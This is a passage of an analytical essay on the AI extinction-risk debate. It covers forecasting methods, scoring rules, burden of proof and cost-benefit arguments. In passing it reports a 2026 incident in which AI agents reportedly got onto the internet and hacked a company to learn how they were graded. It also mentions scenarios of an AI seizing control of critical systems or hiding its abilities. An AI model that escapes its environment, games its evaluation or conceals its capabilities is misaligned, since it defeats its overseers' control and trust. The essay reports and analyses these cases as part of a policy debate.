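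The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a person's intuition about AI must itself come from past cases or some theory, so it is unreliable if those are. When they read the written arguments from the 2022 tournament, they found the same speculation that anyone might offer. For example, an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to give it control, it might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident, or it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

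Careful forecasters try to allow for the possibility that their reasoning is wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that for improbable catastrophes, this allowance often matters more than the original estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is reasonable, but no model can calculate the probability that it is mistaken. So a forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice will end up with a guess, even after starting from a calculation.

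Breaking the question into steps creates another problem, which titotal illustrates with a mistake by the election forecaster Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50% chance at each, which works out to 1.6%. But the stages were connected. A candidate who survives the first few is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances in the later ones go up. If surviving the first stage had guaranteed all the others, the right answer would have been 50%. Estimates of AI risk often multiply several steps in the same way, and errors can compound with each additional step.

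### Why a good forecasting record does not help

People often trust a forecaster without hearing any reasons, because the forecaster has been right before. Some people trusted Samotsvety's 17% estimate for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such records are invaluable in politics, but they doubt that skill in one field carries over to a very different one. For example, an excellent record of predicting elections would not be a reason to believe someone who announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

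A forecaster's record is also very weak evidence of how well they judge rare events. Suppose forecaster A puts the risk of extinction at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better record. A may have built that record on ordinary questions and still overestimate rare dangers by a factor of 10,000.

To show how hard such an error is to detect, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They ask how many forecasts we would need from each to have a 95% chance of seeing F, the better forecaster, score higher.

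Of the two common scoring rules, the logarithmic score needs about a hundred million forecasts to tell F from G, and the Brier score needs about a trillion. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

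The reason is that F's lead is tiny compared with the effect of luck. G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. F and G differ only when the true probability is below ε, which is the case for a fraction ε of the events. On those events, F's average advantage is roughly proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and to ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, F's lead is therefore on the order of ε² or ε³, respectively.

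The variance of a single score is about 0.1 under either rule, so chance typically shifts the average of N scores by about √(0.1/N). F's lead is visible only when N is large enough that this shift is smaller than the lead. Squaring both quantities shows that N must grow as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. When ε is 0.01, these are 10⁸ and 10¹².

These powers make the result very sensitive to the floor, as one can see by repeating the sum for some of the estimates in the debate:

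| G's floor | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median in 2022) | about 5 billion | about 300 trillion |
| 1% (Narayanan and Kapoor's example) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| 3% (AI experts' median in 2022) | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| 10% (the least that Hubinger's estimate allows) | about 10,000 | about 1 million |

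The estimates that alarm the public belong in the bottom row or beyond it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave the odds circulating that September as "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". Most people will never make ten thousand forecasts, but a large forecasting team could collect that many. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a systematic tendency to overestimate rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". Their claim is fair for a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million, but too strong for one who never goes below 10%. The totals are this high partly because F and G forecast different events and so have separate luck. They would be much lower if both answered the same questions.

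None of this supports Hubinger's number. Someone can be right to give 0.1% to a hundred other unlikely events and still be badly wrong about AI, and a score over all those events would hardly show it. But to dismiss an estimate of 10% or more, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely mainly on their claim that skill at forecasting elections doesn't carry over to AI. Their calculation is most damaging to low estimates such as the superforecasters' 0.38%. Advocates of regulation can fall back on the argument that even 0.38% is enough to justify action, but that argument is much weaker if nobody can tell 0.38% from one in a million.

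Extinction forecasts also take too long to check, so the tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. In earlier trials, such as those on the effects of COVID policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. It assumes that forecasters who try harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way of guessing what the others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption because there is so little evidence about AI extinction to find. The second became doubtful when the organisers published the 2022 medians, since participants can now use those to guess one another's forecasts. A future tournament might therefore show more agreement even if nobody has learned anything new.

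### Why the estimates may be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the forecasters' errors are overestimates, so averaging many estimates would not cancel much of the error, as it would if the errors were random. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who believe that can reasonably worry that it will change the world for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment. The forecasting community also overlaps heavily with effective altruism, where concern about extinction is common. Election forecasters who always favoured the sitting president would discover their bias after a few elections, but AI forecasters get no such correction.

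These suspicions are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure how large the effect is. The superforecasters also fit the theory badly, because they come from the forecasting community but gave much lower estimates than the AI experts.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while overestimating the probability of a rare event brings only a small one. Suppose someone thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the true risk is 0.01% and a one-in-five chance that it is 10%. This person would expect the best score from reporting the average, about 2%, even though they think the risk is probably 200 times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, here 0.01%, may be closer to what we mean by a person's true belief.

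In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the probabilities behind them are uncertain across several orders of magnitude. A government can't just use the median instead, because calculating expected deaths requires the average.

Forecasters might also underestimate the risk, for example because people tend to expect the future to resemble the present, a bias that titotal mentions. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons to expect underestimates less persuasive and deliberately leave them out. They argue that people who use high estimates to justify restrictions must answer doubts about those estimates, and that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions. This follows from their view of legitimacy, but it means that their list of biases covers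 only one side and can't show that the estimates are too high on balance.

The best evidence that an estimate can be far off comes from an experiment that titotal describes but Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". With these changes, the median for any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

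The likely cause is anchoring, people's tendency when unsure to guess close to a number they have just seen. The lightning example may have pulled the answers down. But percentages may pull them up, since people rarely use a percentage for anything below 1%. The experiment tested the public, not experts, and doesn't show which format is more accurate, but people who quote a p(doom) nearly always give it as a percentage.

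Another of titotal's explanations is a mistaken idea of humility, in which people treat knowing little about an event as a reason to think it likely. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may feel it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so put the chance at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

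Probability estimates are especially prone to this kind of mistake because a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a guess at the chance of extinction can be too high by any factor. A guess at the population of Tanzania, by contrast, can be wrong by perhaps five orders of magnitude at most, since everyone knows that it lies between a tiny state's and a few billion. In one survey that titotal cites, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

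### How policymakers use the numbers

Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They think the episode is typical of how experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. If the purpose is only to signal that some experts are worried, they would prefer people to say so in words. They praise the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement for doing this, although they strongly disagree with it.

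They worry more about a policymaker who takes the number literally. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because someone who wrongly disbelieves loses an eternity of happiness. Someone who counts every person who might ever live can argue the same way about extinction. Preventing it then comes before everything else at any probability above zero, so it no longer matters whether the estimate is 10% or one in a trillion.

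The probability matters a great deal if one counts only people alive today. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify spending vastly more on prevention, and perhaps stopping AI development altogether. They object to basing such drastic decisions on a number that has no method behind it. They also cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different policies if one is better supported. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that the AI estimates do badly on two of three measures of support, because the estimates lack a sound basis in evidence and reasonable people's opinions differ too widely.

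### What Narayanan and Kapoor recommend instead

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want forecasters to stop publishing, but they ask them to explain their evidence and methods, as the tournament did. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' answers. They see more value in forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because the outcomes are known soon enough for forecasters to build a relevant record. The usefulness of these forecasts still depends on how the question is worded. In 2024 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought policymakers could learn very little from it, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams.

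They advised governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. They also said that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, and promised to explain why. They did so in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control. They call this a worldview and do not attach probabilities to it.

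In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also explain what kind of uncertainty they see in the extinction debate. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, so the 2% reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor think the uncertainty about an AI catastrophe is like the asteroid's, since the true risk may be zero and research could help us find out. This fits awkwardly with their 2024 argument that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, depends on how people govern the technology, because we can't learn from research what governments will decide in 2035.

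Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce the uncertainty by funding research on how criminals actually use AI and by considering whether to require companies to report failures. Their main recommendation is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. Examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and help for defenders against cyberattacks. They expect people on both sides to accept most of these measures because the measures are useful whatever the risk of extinction.

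They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open models. They consider it unenforceable because the necessary knowledge is already widespread. It would also concentrate power in a few hands and leave society badly exposed if the restrictions failed.

But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models and more competition, which would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if it isn't. They still recommend pursuing these policies, cautiously and with a readiness to change course. That advice is hard to defend without some idea of how likely an uncontrollable superintelligence is. Someone who put the chance at 30% would probably not follow it, so Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be relying on an unstated low probability of their own.

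They returned to the question of justification in 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI's dangers make it abnormal (Thompson, 2026). Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, turns the principle of 2024 into a sliding scale. A measure needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, if it restricts people who wouldn't be the ones causing the harm, or if the government bypasses ordinary lawmaking to impose it. Voluntary testing before a model's release needs relatively little justification, while licensing powerful models or restricting open ones would need much more. The scale permits precaution, so it is more flexible than a rule against acting on any belief that reasonable people reject.

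Most of the May 2026 essay concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Kapoor and Narayanan can argue from history. Nuclear controls worked to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and they expect rivals to match the best models within months. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience is hard to put into practice because it needs many agencies to legislate, spend money and cooperate, which the US government does badly. This makes a quick order restricting AI companies more tempting.

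In September 2026, within days of Hubinger's post, Kapoor and Narayanan published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) notes that they did not respond directly to Hubinger's 10% estimate. They argued that giving AI systems the right goals can't be the only protection. They also wanted companies to confine and monitor the systems, possible victims to use AI to defend themselves, and operators of critical infrastructure to plan how to recover from an attack. A government could adopt these measures without first agreeing on a p(doom).

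The events that prompted the essay are harder to reconcile with their 2025 argument that an AI with dangerous habits would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. In the most prominent incident of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The agents were still taking a test, and nobody had trusted them with an important task.

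## Replies to the unreliability objection and the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay soon drew replies from people who make forecasts or rely on them. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, attributed the whole essay to a misunderstanding of how to reason with probabilities. Molly Hickman answered the essay more carefully the same year. She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, and before that for the Forecasting Research Institute, so she was also defending her own profession.

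### The case for keeping the numbers

Hickman first argues that policymakers who give up numbers have to use words, which are vaguer. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Numbers don't remove all the vagueness, since Lina Khan could call 15% optimistic. But because she gave a number, people could see at once that they disagreed with her.

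With numbers, we can also see how people would respond to news. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts extinction at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Then hackers use AI to shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic's estimate rises to one in a thousand, and the worrier's rises to 10.2%. The sceptic's estimate rises by a larger factor because the sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance, while the worrier had given it 80%.

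The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of having to say "one in a thousand" already contributes 1 in 100,000 to the risk, ten times the sceptic's original total of one in a million. Hickman calls the jump tenfold, which would have been consistent. The error supports her case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only gone from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

Her best real example is the invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023. The forecast rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The forecast combined conflicting reports into a single probability, which someone reading the newspapers would have found hard to do.

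Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this, since they don't object to geopolitical forecasting. Metaculus users found out within three months that they had been revising their forecasts in the right direction. People can revise a p(doom) just as often, but they don't get that confirmation. Hickman largely gives up the headline figure anyway. She thinks the exact spread of the estimates matters less than identifying what would come before a catastrophe and how much risk a policymaker is willing to accept.

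Her argument about the critics' own forecasts is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommended policies that suit a range of possible estimates. She asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. Anyone who gives policy advice has some view of the risk, and refusing to write that view down makes it harder to check.

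### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In 2023, Scott Alexander attacked a cruder version of the objection, which the economist Tyler Cowen had made in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay first published on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology. He wrote that no one at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era knew what was coming, and that it was still good that people went ahead. He called extinction by AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine.

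In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander reduced this argument to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He tried three ways of justifying that inference and tested them on a hypothetical hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Past events don't settle where the probability should start, because no starship has ever come before and people can choose the comparison that suits them. One could say it should start very low because new things rarely kill everyone. A hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming have not killed us, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times, by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has arisen and its predecessor has disappeared, which suggests a risk near 100%.

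Counting possibilities is another way to estimate the risk, but it fails because they aren't equally likely. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, and if there are a hundred such stories, the one in which they kill us gets 1%. Anyone could halve that estimate by inventing another hundred. One could also treat unproven claims as false, which Alexander compares to doctors early in the COVID pandemic saying there was no evidence that the virus spread between people when nobody had yet looked.

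Alexander's starship example is a good answer to "we don't know, so don't worry", but it doesn't show how much to worry. His own figure at the time, 33%, came from judgement. He also doesn't address Cowen's most interesting remark, that destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments by which a society copes, so people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. That claim about bias could be true even if the starship deserves our full attention.

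As a reader pointed out in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, radical uncertainty about AI's safety would make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. It should therefore count against pessimists' estimates too, and more against Yampolskiy's 99.99% than Hubinger's 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy, because they never conclude that AI will be fine. But an early commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked how they could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. The commenter agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but said the same should hold if it is high.

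The two claims are compatible in principle. A doctor can know that a drug raises a patient's chance of dying without knowing what that chance is. But the doctor has seen what the drug does to other patients, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor rely on an argument that restrictions concentrate power and weaken society's defences. This is the kind of untested reasoning that they reject in forecasts of doom.

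### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want restrictions must defend the estimates behind them, so "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". On this view, a critic only has to show that nobody has established that the risk is high, not that it is low. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, took the same side, saying that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power because of a risk that is far from certain.

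This principle works well against a ban on open models, because most people who download one will never hurt anyone. It works less well in defense of a company that is trying to build a superintelligence. If the people worried about extinction are right, the company is risking the lives of everyone else, most of whom never agreed to it. Those who worry could use the same principle to reply that the belief that the project is safe is also controversial, and that reasonable people reject it.

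Kapoor and Narayanan's own 2026 sliding scale supports the same conclusion. Under it, a law limited to the few companies building the most powerful systems would need extra justification only because the harm hasn't happened yet.

Putting the whole burden of proof on the companies also causes problems. Drug makers must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, but they can test it on volunteers. No trial could show that a future superintelligence won't kill everyone, so a government that demanded such proof would in effect ban the technology, whatever the true risk.

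One reply is to make a more modest demand, which requires less evidence. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* starts from the principle that we should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. It counts as credible even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident of surviving. It concludes that we should investigate further and invest in precautions. A commenter objected that governments, universities and AI companies no longer neglect the risk, but this concerns how much more to do and doesn't refute the principle. The principle is so modest, though, that most critics of p(doom) could accept it too.

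A burden of proof determines what a government should do when neither side can prove its case. It doesn't show which side is right, so a government that follows the rule could still allow a disaster.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's questions had short deadlines, so it was possible to see how well the participants had done. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded the 169 participants on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

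| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results are far from independent, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four. They therefore favour the experts by less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

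Outside AI, the experts also lost their lead over the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. It looks as if the experts expected more from technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but not for hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

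The most important result for the extinction debate is that participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a good forecasting record is no guide to whose p(doom) to believe. But the superforecasters did worse than the experts on the subject closest to AI extinction, which counts against the claim elsewhere in their essay that anyone who gives weight to these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts'.

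This doesn't show that 3% is right and 0.38% is wrong, because a person can expect both rapid progress and a good outcome. But the institute's 2026 panel of experts gave a much higher risk of catastrophe if progress is rapid than if it is slow, so forecasters who were surprised by the speed have a reason to raise their estimates.

Forecasters in general didn't do very well in the check. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate but still didn't beat the trend formula. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

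Philip Tetlock is also trying to learn about extinction from smaller disasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes his new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Accurate forecasts of the smaller disasters would make these numbers only somewhat more credible, because a billion deaths is a million times more than a thousand, and titotal's terrorism example shows how unreliable such extrapolations are.

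### How small a risk would justify a rule

The defenders' strongest reply is that a government may not need to know whether the risk is 0.38% or 10%. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million when they decide what to spend on safety. At that price, the world's 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. Suppose a rule costs $100 billion and removes 1% of the extinction risk, so that a 10% risk would become 9.9%. The rule pays for itself if

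probability × 1% × $80 quadrillion ≥ $100 billion,

which is true for any probability above 0.0125%, or one in 8,000.

| Probability of extinction | Value of removing 1% of it | Value for each dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $0.8 billion | less than 1 cent |
| 0.0125% (break-even) | $100 billion | $1 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | $3 trillion | $30 |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | $24 trillion | $240 |
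| 10% (the least Hubinger's estimate allows) | $80 trillion | $800 |

The superforecasters' estimate could be thirty times too high and the rule would still break even. The rule also just passes at Narayanan and Kapoor's own threshold for techno-optimism, which is about a thousandth of Khan's 15%, or 0.015%. Freitas-Groff (2023) compared AI with several sets of past events and got probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The rule narrowly fails at the low end of that range and easily passes at the high end. Freitas-Groff concludes that concern about AI is not a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss overrides everything else.

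The margin shrinks if the other inputs change. A US government that counted only American lives would break even at a risk of about 0.3%, just under the superforecasters' median. If the rule cost $100 billion every year until 2100, the break-even risk would be about 0.9%, ignoring interest. The AI experts' estimate would then justify the rule but the superforecasters' would not, so it would matter again whose estimate to trust.

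Economists have done more detailed versions of this calculation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the same $10 million and finds that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. Under most of the assumptions Jones tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even without counting future generations. A working paper of the same title adds a comparison with COVID, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

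*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a government acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year even at the low risk the paper attributes to LeCun, who has declined to name a figure.

None of these calculations depends on the trillions of future people that reminded Narayanan and Kapoor of Pascal's wager. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't use the argument from future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to support preventing catastrophes.

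The critics' best answer is to question the 1% rather than the probability of extinction. Nobody has measured how much any rule lowers that risk, so the 1% is as much a guess as p(doom). The economists' larger figures depend on a similar assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* compares a risky future with one in which the annual payment makes a good outcome certain, and no government can buy that certainty. Jones acknowledges that the answer depends on how effective the spending is. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, sums up Jones's result as a willingness to pay $100 billion to reduce the risk "significantly", and the argument depends mostly on how large that reduction is.

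The rule might also raise the risk. Licences might drive the work to less careful countries, or leave a few companies with dangerous systems and everyone else without defences. If the rule is equally likely to remove 1% of the risk or add 1% to it, its expected benefit is zero, and spending $100 billion on it would not be justified at any p(doom).

But the defenders don't need to be very sure that a rule reduces the risk. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, they need to be about 52% confident that it removes 1% of the risk rather than adding 1%. At 10%, any confidence noticeably above 50% is enough. Mistakes also do more damage at 10%, where a rule that adds 1% to the risk does $80 trillion of harm, so people with a higher p(doom) should examine the rules they support more carefully.

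Harford tells a story about strategic planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even an accurate forecast would not have helped them, because they needed to know whether people would want mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government with a correct p(doom) would know how much a good rule is worth but would still have to find one.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

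Some people who worry about AI extinction oppose waiting for better evidence because they think it will come too late. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, claims no precision for the 50% estimate. Irving wants a pause now, arguing that people still disagree about the most basic questions in AI safety and will keep disagreeing until it is too late to change course.

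The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, on thin evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or unable to act.

Two groups of researchers drew different lessons from this in 2025. Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and colleagues argued in *Science* that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness from companies, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers who look for faults.

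Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, were more suspicious of the slogan "evidence-based policy". They pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s had also called for more evidence and used the delay to protect their business. A high standard of proof also favours risks that are easy to study over harder ones. They listed fifteen goals for regulators, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

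The tobacco comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't fit AI extinction very well. By the mid-1960s, researchers had compared large numbers of smokers and non-smokers and found that the smokers died earlier. Nobody has similar evidence that AI will cause extinction, so a person who asks for more evidence may be asking sincerely.

The two lists overlap so much that the disagreement is mostly about what to do in the meantime. Both groups support rules that make companies reveal what they know, and lawmakers have since passed such rules without writing a probability of extinction into the statutes. These rules are cheap enough to pass the break-even test even when the risk is very low. A rule that cost $100 million and removed a hundredth of 1% of the risk would break even at a risk of 0.00125%, a tenth of the earlier threshold. But the rules help against extinction only if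 a dangerous system gives some warning. If it hides its abilities until it is too powerful to stop, incident reports won't reveal the danger in time.

### Timothy Gowers tries to make up his mind

In October 2026 the British mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers described facing these arguments without expertise in AI (Gowers 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had given up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal that summer. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman, but he joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and, with so much at stake, wanted many people to be thinking about it.

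His version of the expected-value argument is that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives on average if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%. Even this modest case for research depends on p(doom) more than it seems to. The sum is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. But for someone who starts at the superforecasters' 0.38%, that would mean removing more than a quarter of the risk, which is a lot to expect of a mathematics institute. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, the figure falls to about 800,000 lives at 10% and about 31,000 at 0.38%.

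Gowers admits that he avoided the subject for years. He feared that if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he would have to do something about it or be unable to look his young grandson in the face. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons people who work on AI might exaggerate the risk. Reluctance like Gowers's is a reason other people might underestimate it, and he noticed his own only because he was unusually honest with himself.

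He doesn't offer a p(doom), and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. Instead, he sorts the arguments into layers. The first layer is the objections that occur to everyone, the second is the standard replies, the third is the answers to those replies, and so on. When people dismiss the risk because of a first-layer objection, he asks them to find out what the reply is. This is a more useful test of a sceptic than asking for a percentage, and it applies just as well to believers.

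He says he would have failed it not long before. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released, and he suspects his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky. His main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us.

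## The objection that extinction by AI is science fiction

Some critics deny that AI can cause human extinction, at least with any technology we know how to build. Gowers's old argument, for example, is that an AI must have wants before it can want to kill us. This objection doesn't depend on how forecasters arrive at a probability, because if nobody can build a superintelligence, the chance that one kills everyone is zero. Critics often call extinction by AI science fiction, some as an insult and others as shorthand for a technical argument.

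### Ridicule and reasons

The blogger Nathan Hamiel wrote *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) in reply to Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic engineer whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post. Hamiel compares the extinction scenario to "a phoenix rising from a sewer" and partly blames films for people's belief in it, arguing that those who have watched many stories about murderous robots come to think them likely. That may be true of the public, but it doesn't count against the scenario. Jules Verne's readers knew of Moon flights only from fiction, and people later went to the Moon.

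Hamiel argues that the people who warn of extinction never explain how it would happen. In his experience, they answer that a superintelligence would figure it out, which he calls "magic, not technology". A common reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move. That is true if both start with the same pieces, but a grandmaster who starts with only a king can't win. Critics can therefore reasonably ask what resources an AI would have.

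He also says that a study by RAND, a US research institute, found no evidence that AI could cause extinction. The sentence he quotes is weaker. The researchers "could not show in any of our scenarios that AI could definitely" threaten humanity with extinction, and they could not rule it out. They could have found some evidence that AI could cause extinction and still been unable to prove it.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, used the "science fiction" label more carefully. She called for policy based on "science, not science fiction" shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the phrase came up again. According to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on 'science'*, she wanted policymakers to concentrate on what AI can do now and ignore grand visions of the future, "whether utopia or apocalypse". Her reason was that chatbots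 and AI assistants have no intentions, free will or consciousness.

Li's maxim is a good rule against careless speculation, but scientists also predict things that haven't happened yet. For example, governments cut carbon emissions because of forecasts for 2100. A forecast should be judged by how well the evidence supports it, so critics who call it science fiction still have to show that the evidence is weak.

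### Newport's two essays

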